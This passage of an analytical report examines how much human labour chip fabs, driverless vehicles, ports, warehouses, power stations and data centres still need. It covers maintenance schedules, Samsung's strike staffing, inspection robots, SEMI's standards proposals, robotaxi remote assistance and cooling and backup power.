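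Software can schedule maintenance and run much of the requalification afterwards, but the maintenance itself requires manual work and some judgement. For example, a technician who opens a chamber to free a sticking wafer lift may find one worn part and decide to replace its neighbours too, because the tool is already out of action.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* gives an example of a maintenance schedule from Pannese, a specialist at the software company PDF Solutions. A robot that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber is rated for 11 million cycles. At 86,000 moves a day, about one a second, it would reach that limit after 127 days, so the fab services it every 90. Pannese estimates that each service costs around $21 million by multiplying the 7,200 wafers the tool would have processed by $3,000 each. That is surely too high,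 since most of those wafers are delayed rather than lost, and one tool adds only a small part of a wafer's value.

These intervals allow a rough estimate of how long such robots would last without technicians. Suppose a fab has many of them and spreads their services evenly over the 90-day interval. If every technician left today, the robot closest to its next service would reach its rated life in about 37 days, and the most recently serviced one in 127. The real times would probably be much shorter, because other parts wear out sooner and random faults would stop some tools on the first day.

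A fab can tolerate tool failures better than an assembly line can, because it has several copies of most tools and can send batches of wafers to the others when one breaks. Production of a given chip stops only when every tool of a type it needs is down, although it slows well before that.

Breakdowns take up a large share of maintenance time. McKinsey's *Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?*, which mainly concerns older fabs that use wafers of 200 mm or less, reports that some plants spend more time on unplanned maintenance than on planned work. When a tool goes down, managers resort to firefighting in 40 to 70% of cases. (A report on a SEMI workshop says that fab managers spend 40 to 70% of their *time* firefighting, which may misquote McKinsey's figure.) McKinsey estimates that an hour of planned maintenance typically saves three or four hours of unplanned maintenance. It also finds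 that a missing or late spare part can make a stoppage up to six times as long, and robot technicians would have to wait for the part too.

Chip factories also need people for several other jobs. The largest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light, arrive in many crates, and the manufacturer's engineers spend months assembling and adjusting them. Workers connect deliveries of gases and chemicals and look after the pumps, exhausts and drains. When a machine develops a fault that the factory's own staff cannot fix, its manufacturer sends a service engineer.

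Finding out why a batch of chips failed depends less on being in the factory. If the transistors switch at the wrong voltage, for example, an engineer may suspect the few tools that grow the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, and search their sensor records and maintenance notes for a recent change. AI is well suited to this. Presenters at SEMI's workshop reported that automatic classification of defects had cut the search for a cause from days to hours, but warned that purely statistical models can flag a coincidence as a cause. Sometimes someone has to look inside the tool to confirm a diagnosis.

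### How many people a fab needs on site

In 2021, an executive at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, told an industry conference that each of its plants had 2,000 to 5,000 machines and that only equipment engineers had to be on site during the pandemic. Other staff could oversee operations from elsewhere in Taiwan or from the United States. AI handled all production scheduling and machine adjustment for the 5-nanometre generation, then TSMC's newest. Zafar relays this account from the newspaper United Daily News in *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*.

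This description of an emergency arrangement is five years old and second-hand, and it does not give the number of equipment engineers. Still, it shows that people who monitored and planned production could leave the building, while those who repaired the machines had to stay. If each machine needed just one service every 90 days, a plant of that size would need 22 to 56 services a day.

More recent figures come from a dispute over bonuses at Samsung Electronics. In May 2026, before a planned 18-day strike, Samsung asked a South Korean court to keep enough people at work to make its chip lines safe and stop wafers from spoiling. Kim (2026) reports in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* that Samsung put the number at about 7,000 on a weekday, or 8.9% of the roughly 78,000 employees in its chip division. The unions replied that the lower staffing of a weekend or holiday would be enough.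 Samsung had an interest in a high estimate, and the unions in a low one.

The court ordered the unions to maintain usual staffing but did not specify how many workers that meant. According to Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026), the order covered fire protection, exhaust and drainage systems as well as work that protects the wafers. So even a fab that has stopped making chips needs people to keep it safe.

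The 8.9% figure understates the share of staff needed for normal production, because Samsung meant the 7,000 to prevent damage, not to maintain normal output. But a chip division also employs designers, researchers and salespeople who never touch a production tool, so the number needed to run the fabs must lie between 7,000 and the division's total staff.

Estimates of how much output would fall without the usual staff vary widely. On 23 April, many workers attended a rally at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex and then missed the night shift. According to union figures reported in SemiMedia's *Samsung wafer output drops 58%, memory down 18% amid labor dispute* (2026), production fell by about 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and by about 18% in memory chips. Foundry lines usually handle a wider range of products, so they may need more human decisions.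 The union also had reason to stress the damage. Industry observers cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) considered a full shutdown highly unlikely and discussed a slowdown in memory production of up to 5%.

Before a planned strike, Samsung fed fewer new wafers into its fabs and put lithography, etching and cleaning tools on standby, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*. Financial News (2026) calls this gradual slowdown a "warm-down", which reduces the risk of damaging wafers and equipment. Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* reports that staff also began removing about 15,000 carriers, holding some 360,000 wafers, from the automated transport system at Pyeongtaek. If the system had stopped during the strike, the wafers could have been stuck in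 it.

Samsung and the unions reached an agreement before the end of May, so nobody found out how well the fabs would have run with reduced staff for 18 days. The company's precautions suggest that it did not expect the automation to run them safely on its own for that long.

Samsung aims to automate its chip factories completely by the end of the decade, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). As part of this, about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined a platform that gives them live data from the production lines. A supplier can now diagnose a faulty tool remotely without sending a technician, as it previously had to, but someone must still go in if the tool needs a new part.

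### What robots do in fabs today

The robots that walk around fabs today mostly inspect equipment. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont plant for more than four years. In an interview published by Boston Dynamics, Samantha Garrison of GlobalFoundries says that the fab depends on a lot of peripheral equipment and that Spot collects data on how that equipment is performing. Sending a robot with a camera from machine to machine is cheaper than fitting sensors to hundreds of old pumps and gauges.

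The best figures come from Singapore, where two Spot robots have walked nearly 900 kilometres since April and completed more than 90,000 inspections with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). They work in the sub-fab, the floor beneath the cleanroom that houses supporting equipment such as pumps. At that rate, about 900 inspections failed in under eight months, or roughly four a day between the two robots. This hardly matters for a temperature reading, which the robot can take again, but a robot that failed at one repair in a hundred could contaminate a chamber or break an expensive part, and a person would have to fix the damage.

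Intel uses the same model of robot. *From Reactive to Prescriptive*, by Robison, Unwin and Kovalchick, describes a fleet that patrols the company's fabs around the clock, looking for hot spots and other signs of trouble. The robots carry out 16 kinds of inspection.

Chipmakers have begun to prepare for robots that do more. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027. According to Evertiq, the company aims to evaluate possible uses, work out what integration would require and begin training for specific tasks, so it has not yet settled what Atlas will do. Samsung has set up an organisation to develop robots for its fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the organisation to target preventive maintenance first.

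Samsung is also in talks with its rivals SK hynix and Micron about a common charging standard for mobile fab robots (Chen, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, 2026). The talks cover batteries, chargers and connectors. They are still among working-level staff, with no approved specification or schedule (EconoTimes, *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot*, 2026).

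### SEMI's case for standards

In April 2026 SEMI published a white paper on automating preventive maintenance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* says that the paper draws on a 2025 industry survey, interviews and a review of technical trends, and that it describes current maintenance as "labor-intensive, experience-based". Shim's summary for SEMI, *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, says that fabs have made rapid progress in using AI to optimise their processes but still rely heavily on people for maintenance. This exposes workers to hazardous materials, risks contaminating the tools and makes results vary between technicians.

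More than 97% of component logistics make no provision for handling by robots, so even if a robot could fit a new part, a person would usually have to bring it to the tool and unpack it. Shim does not explain what the percentage counts, which could be types of part, packages or deliveries. The paper also finds an average gap of more than eight years between recognising the need for standards and deploying them in fabs. If that gap runs from the 2025 survey, fabs would deploy the standards in 2033 or later, several years after Samsung's target for unmanned fabs.

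SEMI attributes the delay to four causes: tool designs that do not suit robots, data that each manufacturer labels differently, packaging and logistics planned without automation in mind, and scheduled maintenance that is poorly connected to the systems that predict failures. It proposes standards in eight areas.

| Area for standardisation | Example of what it might cover |
|---|---|
| Robot-ready equipment design | Panels, bolts and handles that a robot can reach and grip |
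| Universal robot interfaces | One way for any robot to dock with a tool and exchange signals |
| Data dictionaries and communication protocols | The same name and unit for the same reading on every tool |
| Logistics and packaging | Boxes of spare parts that a robot can identify, carry and open |
| Modular equipment design | Worn parts grouped in a unit that comes out whole |
| Cleanliness and safety | Limits on the particles a robot may shed, and rules for working near people |
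| Links between preventive and predictive maintenance | A sensor warning that automatically triggers a service |
| Validation with digital twins | Rehearsal of a repair on a software model of the tool |

SEMI concludes that the remaining obstacle to autonomous fabs is interoperability rather than technology. The history of wafer handling offers some support for this. Overhead vehicles can serve tools from dozens of manufacturers because the carriers and load ports follow common standards, and a single production system can command the tools because they share message formats. Maintenance has no equivalent standards, so a robot that has learned to open one manufacturer's chamber may be useless on another's, and the market for each maintenance robot is small.

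But a lack of common standards cannot be the whole explanation. A large chipmaker owns many copies of the same tool, and the tool's manufacturer controls its design and servicing. Together they could build a maintenance robot for that one model without waiting for the rest of the industry. If the technology were ready, at least a few such robots should already be in routine use. *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, a keynote abstract from the chip industry trade fair SEMICON Korea, also cites missing standards as a cause, but it says that maintenance automation "remains confined to isolated pilot projects".

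The Korean industry group working on these standards is starting with robots that carry parts and with the packaging of those parts, according to SEMI's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*. It plans to move on later to robots that work alongside technicians and to fully automated maintenance. Carrying a standard box is close to what fabs already do with wafers. Replacing a worn part inside a chamber is harder because the space is tight, surfaces are fragile and bolts may have seized.

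Some of the eight areas require engineering as well as agreement. Someone has to redesign a chamber before a robot can remove its worn parts as a single unit, and the new design must process wafers as well as the old one did. Tools already in use may run for decades, so a standard for new equipment would take a long time to reach most of a fab.

Cost and caution add to the delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Predictive maintenance cuts equipment downtime while boosting fab efficiency* gives several reasons why fabs were slow to adopt software that predicts failures, including the up-front investment and the fear that any change would cause expensive downtime, as well as gaps in communication standards. Such software is much less risky than a robot inside a tool. SEMI's workshop report says an unplanned stoppage can cost up to $1 million an hour. A fab manager has little reason to let an unproven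 robot open a working tool when a trained technician is available.

SEMI writes standards, so it is likely to see problems that standards can solve. Its diagnosis is convincing for delivering parts and exchanging data. But no robot has yet demonstrated the skill and reliability needed for the repair itself in a working fab, and a common interface would not provide them. Better AI control could even reduce the need for standards, because a robot that can handle unfamiliar panels and bolts does not need every manufacturer to use the same ones.

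### Packaging and test

The chips on a finished wafer cannot be used until they are packaged. Machines cut the wafer apart, mount each chip on a base, connect it electrically and seal it. Other machines then test it. AI processors need complex packaging that joins the processor to stacks of memory chips, so a fab without a packaging plant could not supply a data centre.

Packaging and test plants have traditionally used much more manual labour than wafer fabs. SEMI's article on factory automation, which cites nothing later than October 2020, says they remained in a manual phase for years after wafer fabs had left it. Many of these plants are in Southeast Asia, where low wages gave companies little reason to automate. SEMI sets out five levels of automation for them. The first includes automatic transport and defect tracking, and the second adds dispatching software and run-to-run control,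 both of which advanced wafer fabs already have. At the third and fourth levels, software predicts problems and makes decisions in real time. The fifth is full automation, which SEMI says depends on whether the weakest part of the system works.

Some companies have automated faster than this suggests. ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, started investing in lights-out operations in 2015 and had 25 lights-out factories by 2021, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It had also trained more than 600 automation engineers. As with other lights-out plants, the label is weak evidence about how much maintenance people still do.

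ASE's experience supports part of SEMI's argument about standards. Packaging companies historically did not use the message formats that wafer fabs rely on, so ASE asked for all new equipment to comply with them and built converters for its older machines. Physical handling was harder to standardise. A wafer stays in the same kind of carrier for most of its time in the fab, but Won Lee of Amkor, another packaging company, explains that the carrier changes form repeatedly during assembly. Each change may require a different feeder or gripper, so packaging plants need more customised automation than wafer fabs do.

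## Driverless trucks, mines, ports and warehouses

The overhead vehicles in a fab run on rails, but a haul truck in a mine or a taxi in a city has to determine where it is, detect what is in front of it and plan where to go next. Engineers solved these problems first on private sites, where they could plan the roads and keep most people out, and later on public streets.

### What replaces the driver

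A driverless vehicle usually starts with a detailed map. In an open-pit mine, the map goes out of date whenever an excavator moves the edge of the pit. At the Yimin coal mine in northern China, the trucks collect mapping data as they drive, and the shared map updates within minutes, according to Huanqiu.

The vehicle then has to find its position on the map. Mine trucks use satellite positioning, which a nearby fixed station corrects to within a few centimetres. Automated ports have often buried transponders in the pavement, and many warehouse robots read coded markers on the floor. Robotaxis compare laser scans of the street with a stored map, because tall buildings can block satellite signals.

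Cameras, radar and laser scanners look for anything that the map doesn't show. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* describes trucks that combine such sensors with a system that tracks nearby vehicles, and that slow or stop when they expect a conflict. How far ahead the sensors must see depends on the stopping distance,

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second, a loaded mine truck at 40 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 36 metres. A highway truck at 105 km/h needs about 120 metres even if it brakes twice as hard, and a warehouse robot moving at a brisk walking pace needs about two. Slow vehicles on a private site can simply stop whenever they are unsure, but a truck that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger.

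A dispatcher, usually a program, decides where each vehicle goes. For example, an empty mine truck might be four minutes from excavator A and seven from excavator B. B is idle, while A needs six more minutes to fill the trucks already there. The truck could therefore start loading after six minutes at A or seven at B, which makes A the better choice unless another truck will get there first. If that other truck takes three minutes to fill, loading at A would have to wait until nine minutes from now, and B would be better. *Real-time scheduling method for unmanned mining trucks in open-pit mines* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises most existing methods for counting only the trucks already on their way.

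Finally, the operator limits where the vehicles may go. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) classes today's driverless taxis as Level 4, meaning they drive themselves only within set areas and conditions. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, is "not currently in sight".

### Haul trucks in open-pit mines

Mines were among the first places to use large driverless vehicles commercially. The Japanese mining machinery maker Komatsu introduced its driverless system in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck, a model that carries 290 tonnes, in April 2026 (Komatsu, 2026). The system has moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material, according to Pitts (2026).

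GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The trade publication Mining Technology gave the firm's count for July 2025 as 3,832 and expected it to approach 5,000 only by the end of 2030. The 2026 count includes trucks that are ready for driverless work, so some may still have drivers. But it may miss some trucks in China, where People's Daily (2026) reported more than 4,000 in operation by the end of 2025.

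Autonomous machines are still a small part of the mining industry. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* put the autonomous share of mine trucks, underground loaders and surface drills at 4.2%, although well over 10% of Australia's haul trucks were autonomous or ready to be. Ten of the almost 300 mines with autonomous or remotely operated equipment had 30% of the machines, according to Mining Technology. A large mine can spread the cost of maps, radio coverage and a control room over hundreds of trucks.

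In a typical cycle, the dispatcher sends an empty truck to an excavator. The excavator's operator marks where the truck should stop, and the truck backs into place. The operator fills the truck, which then drives to a crusher or a waste heap and tips out its load. A truck that works around the clock would need at least four drivers on 40-hour weeks, so the savings are large. But someone still operates most excavators, from the cab or from a distance, and other people grade the roads, fuel the trucks, change their tyres and watch the fleet from a control room. Staffed vehicles often share the site. Zhang (2026) reports that the Chinese supplier EACON, which had more than 2,300 driverless trucks running in December 2025, designed its system to let them share roads, loading points and dumps with staffed trucks.

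Yimin has gone further than most mines, with 100 electric trucks that have no cab. Each carries 90 tonnes and, according to the mine's owner, does 20% more work than a truck with a driver. The mine still has a department that operates and maintains the trucks, and Huanqiu interviewed its head. In January 2026, People's Daily (2026) still described truly unmanned mines as something China hoped to develop over the next few years.

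### Container terminals

Container ports are easier to automate than the variety of their cargo would suggest, because almost all of it arrives in steel boxes of a few standard sizes with the same corner fittings. A terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless carriers in 1993, long before any city had driverless taxis.

In a highly automated terminal, a crane lifts a container off the ship and sets it on a driverless carrier, which takes it to the storage yard. An automatic crane there stacks the container and later brings it to the edge of the yard for a truck or train. When the fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port opened in December 2017, it had 50 driverless carriers, with plans for a total of 130.

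The cranes that unload the ship are harder to automate, because the ship moves with the water and the container may not hang straight. At many automated terminals, an operator in an office handles the last few metres of the lift, or takes over when the automatic system fails to lock on. One operator can often operate more than one crane, since the trolley makes much of each trip automatically.

Lashing is the hardest manual job to automate. Dockworkers climb among the stacks to attach or release the steel rods that hold containers to the ship. At most ports, workers also remove the twist-locks that join containers together. Others connect refrigerated containers to power, inspect damaged ones and repair the cranes and carriers. Terminals keep people out of the automated yard while it runs, so a breakdown there may close part of it until a technician has finished the repair.

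### Warehouse robots

Amazon has the largest known fleet of mobile robots. Forrester's *What If Half Your Employees Were Robots?* reports that in 2025 the company had 1 million robots in its warehouses and about 1.5 million employees. The employee count includes office staff, so the warehouses may have nearly as many robots as people. But most of these robots do a narrow job, and Forrester warns against comparing them with industrial robots in factories.

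A typical Amazon robot is a low, wheeled platform. It slides under a set of shelves, lifts it slightly and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item a customer ordered. The robot then returns the shelves to storage. The worker no longer walks miles of aisles, but still has to find an item such as a toothbrush among dozens of unrelated products and pick it up.

Warehouse robots lift every set of shelves in the same way, whatever is on them, just as a chip factory's overhead vehicles lift identical carriers. They never handle individual items. Workers unload most of the incoming goods, put them on the shelves, pick and pack orders, and repair the robots. When something falls off a shelf in the robots' area, a worker may have to go in and collect it, wearing a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or keep away. Robot arms are taking over some of the picking, and a later section covers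 the models that control them.

Some warehouses normally run with nobody on the floor. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Factories Minus People*, this works best for certain online orders, groceries and industrial spare parts. People supervise from terminals and come in when a machine breaks down. Vijay Narayan of the consultancy Cognizant told the magazine that mixed teams of people and robots would remain the norm for another eight to ten years.

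### Robotaxis and highway trucks

Public roads are much harder to control than a mine or a warehouse, but driverless taxis now carry passengers on a large scale. The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025, according to IEA figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Waymo, the American market leader, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026).

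Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco in September 2026, operating in an area of over 860 square kilometres, and more than 50 in Houston, in an area of 130 square kilometres.

Driverless freight trucks are at an earlier stage. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025) describes pilots and early commercial services, mostly on predictable highway routes such as Interstate 45 in Texas. Like robotaxis, these trucks sometimes need a person's help.

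**What a remote worker may do.** In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote workers can offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If no remote worker answers, the truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

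Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a question to a pool of human agents. The first suitable agent looks at the scene and may confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February had used it only in training. Tesla goes further and lets its staff briefly teleoperate a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

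All the companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case that casts doubt on this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

**Remote help for cars.** None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its cars need help, but California's regulator publishes partial data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles and about four for every 100 rides. Cars must have sent more questions than that if most questions resolved themselves.

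**How many cars each worker covers.** Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. If cars everywhere stopped for help as often as those in California, each would do so roughly once a day, and each agent would handle fewer than two stops an hour. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo had about ten cars for each remote worker employed directly or through contractors. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

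These ratios work only while cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. If each of the 829 cars that drove in the affected area that day had sent one request every ten minutes, 70 agents would have received an average of more than one request each per minute. By early evening, the queue of requests was so long that cars were blocking junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

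In a filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, not all of them caused by the dark traffic lights. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so a person fetched the car in at most about 60 cases. Waymo has since enabled its cars to recognize when an area has lost power, so that they send fewer questions. An AI model could also answer such questions in parallel, which would remove the queue.

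Most of the remaining human work is at the depots. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* puts the staff at about 70 per depot, about as many as the remote agents Waymo has on duty worldwide. Depot workers park and charge the cars, collect their data, deal with technical faults and clean up after passengers. Many work for contractors. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), one worker said the job centred on managing zones of a car park.

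At one San Francisco depot, a Waymo car that needs charging drives itself to an available charger and shows a low-battery sign on its roof, and a technician plugs it in, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day, which uses most of a typical battery, so they can run for only about a day without human help, however well they drive. On 4 July 2026, gridlock kept cars from getting back in time, and several ran out of power and stood in traffic, according to The A.V. Club's *Inside the poo-festooned human labor that keeps Waymo rolling*.

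Waymo still needs people to change tyres and calibrate sensors, according to its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). The company also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open (Min, 2026, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*).

The total saving in labour is still large. Salvador cites a 2024 model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57 to 76%. The result depends on how many cars each worker is assumed to support. The size of Waymo's remote team suggests that at least the remote staff can be small.

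### Which jobs stay manual

In all four cases, companies automated transport before the work at either end of the trip.

| Case | Fleet | Work without a driver | Main work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-pit mines | 5,684 haul trucks, some only ready for driverless use (July 2026) | Carrying rock to a crusher or dump | Operating excavators, road work, tyres, repairs |
| Container terminals | 50 carriers at Yangshan's fourth phase, 130 planned (2017) | Moving and stacking containers | Lashing, difficult crane lifts, repairs |
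| Amazon warehouses | 1 million robots (2025) | Bringing shelves to workers | Handling single items, clearing spills, repairs |
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,000 cars (October 2026) | Driving passengers | Charging, cleaning, remote advice, recovery, repairs |

Loading still needs human workers only where the goods vary. Automatic cranes can load containers because every container has the same corner fittings, while Amazon workers handle individual products. Robotaxi passengers get in by themselves, although they sometimes leave a door open. Rock is irregular too, but an excavator can drop it roughly into a truck, so this job should be easier to automate than picking products such as toothbrushes.

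Refuelling doesn't always need a person. Yimin's battery-exchange system replaces a truck's battery in six minutes, and Amazon's wheeled robots drive onto their own chargers. Waymo still pays someone to plug in its cars, probably because they began as ordinary models with standard charging sockets and the technician is there anyway. An operator that designs the vehicle and the charger together can remove this job with existing technology.

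When a vehicle stops because it can't determine how to proceed, a remote worker, or increasingly software, can get it moving again. Someone has to go to a vehicle with a flat tyre or an empty battery. Repair still needs people in all four settings, with no real exception, just as it does in factories and fabs.

### From the mine to the factory

Driverless machines already work at several stages of iron ore's journey from mine to factory. Automatic drills make the blast holes, and driverless haul trucks carry the broken rock. Rio Tinto has run ore trains without drivers in Western Australia since 2018. Driverless trucks could also carry finished steel from the steelworks along some highways, although few such routes are open.

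Other steps in the chain have no automated version in regular use. Crews still load most blast holes with explosives, and dockworkers lash the containers on ships. Robots unload cardboard boxes from trailers at some warehouses, but people secure awkward loads, such as steel beams or machine tools, to trucks and usually unload them at the factory. No fleet routinely repairs its vehicles or recovers broken-down ones without people.

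The largest gap is at sea, where companies have tested ships that steer themselves but ocean-going cargo ships still sail with crews. Those crews include engineers who clean filters, fix pumps and deal with engine faults. A ship that breaks down in mid-ocean may be days from help, whereas a robotaxi is usually a short drive from a depot. An uncrewed ship would therefore need machinery that can run for several weeks without anyone touching it.

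## Power stations and data centres: how long they run unattended

Some power stations already run for weeks without anyone touching the machinery, while others could barely run for a day. AI depends on a constant supply of electricity from them, because AI models run in data centres, which stop working when they lose power or cooling.

### Power stations with and without staff

A hydroelectric plant is fairly simple to run. Water turns a turbine, a controller adjusts the gates to keep its speed steady, and an operator in a distant control room starts and stops the turbine. A solar farm has almost no moving parts. A coal plant has to crush its fuel, burn it, boil water at high pressure and get rid of the ash, and each step adds machinery that can jam or leak. The entries below are typical, but sites vary a good deal.

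| Plant | Staff on site | Fuel | Routine attention | Likely first cause of a long stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | Often none | Flowing or stored water | Visits every week or month | Debris in the intakes, or a fault that needs a manual reset |
| Solar | Often none | Sunlight | A few visits a year | Failed inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid |
| Wind | None in the turbines | Wind | Service once or twice a year | Manual resets, later worn gearboxes |
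| Gas | A few dozen employees at a large plant, sometimes none on site at a small one | Pipeline, with little storage | Daily rounds at large plants | A fault, or loss of gas pressure |
| Coal | Dozens or more | A pile that lasts weeks | Constant | Coal or ash handling |
| Nuclear | Hundreds | 18 to 24 months' worth in the reactor | Licensed operators always present | Automatic shutdown |

The amount of fuel on site can overstate how long a power station would run unattended. A coal plant may have a month's supply in its yard, but the bunkers beside the boiler often hold only about a day's worth, and people drive the bulldozers that refill them. A nuclear reactor has fuel for over a year but shuts down automatically if it loses its connection to the grid. Diesel generators then power the pumps that cool the fuel, typically for about a week before they need more diesel.

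The xkcd cartoonist Randall Munroe once estimated how long the lights would stay on if everyone vanished. According to a summary on Summiz, fossil-fuel plants would stop within hours, while some wind turbines could last for about three years. An article on Vocal, apparently retelling the same estimate, adds that an operator at the Hoover Dam expected it to run by itself for several years. These are informal guesses. Three years is surely generous for most wind turbines, because they stop for many small faults, some of which need a technician. Most wind and solar farms also need the grid's voltage as a reference, so they switch off in a blackout even when nothing is wrong with them.

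### Balancing and repairing the grid

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand continuously. If a large plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

*f*₀Δ*P* / (2*HS*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the missing power, *S* the capacity of the spinning generators and *H* the number of seconds for which their energy of motion could supply full output. Suppose a 60 Hz grid with 100 GW of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds loses 2 GW. The frequency falls by 0.15 Hz a second. If the grid starts to disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, it has just over three seconds, which is far too short for a person to respond. Batteries and the speed controllers on other turbines therefore add power automatically.

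Protection is automatic too. When lightning strikes a line, a relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second. The breaker closes again shortly afterwards, and service continues if the fault has gone. This is why most substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, need no permanent staff. If a tree is lying on the line, the breaker opens again and stays open until a crew arrives. Disconnecting the line protects the equipment, but each lasting fault leaves the grid with fewer routes for power.

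Data centres have similar protection, which can disturb the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes how one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that spans 13 US states, and made lights flicker from Washington to Chicago.

People still plan which plants will run tomorrow, approve repairs and restart the system after a blackout. An AI model could take over most of the planning, but it could not repair power lines. Gas, coal and nuclear plants supply roughly three-quarters of US electricity. If nobody came to work at any of them, the grid would probably fail within days, even if the dams and solar farms were still working.

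### Backup power and on-site generation

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. The tanks usually hold enough fuel for one to three days, and after that someone has to bring more.

More data centres are building their own power supply. Dylan Patel, whose firm rates AI cloud companies, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade would come from on-site generation. His options included gas turbines, piston engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. On-site generation protects a data centre from grid faults, but most of these machines still need a gas pipeline or fuel deliveries. Piston engines also need fresh oil and spark plugs after a few thousand hours, or several months of continuous running.

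Solar panels with batteries would probably last longest. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output, a 100 MW data centre needs at least 400 MW of them, plus about 1,500 MWh of batteries to get through a 15-hour night. Such a system has hundreds of inverters, so the failure of one removes only a small part of the supply. It could plausibly run for a year or more with declining output, although no one has tried this with a large AI data centre.

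### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Suppose 1 MW of servers has a cooling loop with 10 tonnes of water, which can warm by 15 °C before the servers overheat. If the chillers stop, that takes

10,000 kg × 4.2 kJ/kg °C × 15 °C / 1,000 kW = 630 seconds,

or about ten minutes. AI chips respond to heat by slowing down and eventually switching off. In Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, engineers at the cloud company Modal report that one supplier's chips reached 94 °C and ran at about half their peak speed.

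Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* recounts how a dip in the grid's voltage tripped the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Australia in 2023. Too few people were on site to restart the units, so an automatic system shut down servers to keep them from overheating. Software with the right controls could restart a tripped cooling unit. Operators can therefore reduce their need for staff without using robots, by connecting more equipment to the control system.

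### How often AI chips fail

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), usually eight to a server. Published failure rates differ widely, largely because they cover different events.

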